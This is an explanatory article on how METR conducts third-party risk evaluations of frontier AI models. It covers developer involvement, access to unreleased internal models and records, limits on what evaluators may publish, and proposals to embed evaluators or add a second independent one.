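METR labels each evaluation by whether the developer was involved. Of the 15 it lists, only three had no developer involvement, and all three covered open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Evaluators can test such models without permission, but they still can't see the developer's internal data. For closed models, they depend on the developer for anything beyond the public product.

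Evaluators now want access to much more than an early copy of a model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information such as how the companies use them. Unreleased models matter because a company may have used them for months before outsiders can test them, and evaluators need interviews and internal records to learn about that use because no benchmark shows it.

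Evaluators also need a say over what they publish. OpenAI could block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, while Anthropic could remove evidence but not METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's arrangement is better for readers, because they can notice missing evidence more easily than a missing conclusion. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) names AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

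Separating public from non-public evidence also helps readers see which parts of the argument anyone could repeat. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the two kinds separately. The public evidence includes the system card and early results on a coding benchmark. The non-public evidence includes an internal review of the report and some of the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

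In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving evaluators access similar to what employees have. McCandlish says the METR review is separate from that plan but a good example of the idea.

Embedding evaluators would make their access more regular, but the developer would still hold the evidence and be able to choose who sees it. Thezvi endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would take that choice away from the developer. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the evidence without publishing any secrets. It would help most if it worked separately from METR and collected some of its own data, since two teams with the same company-selected files could make the same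 mistake.
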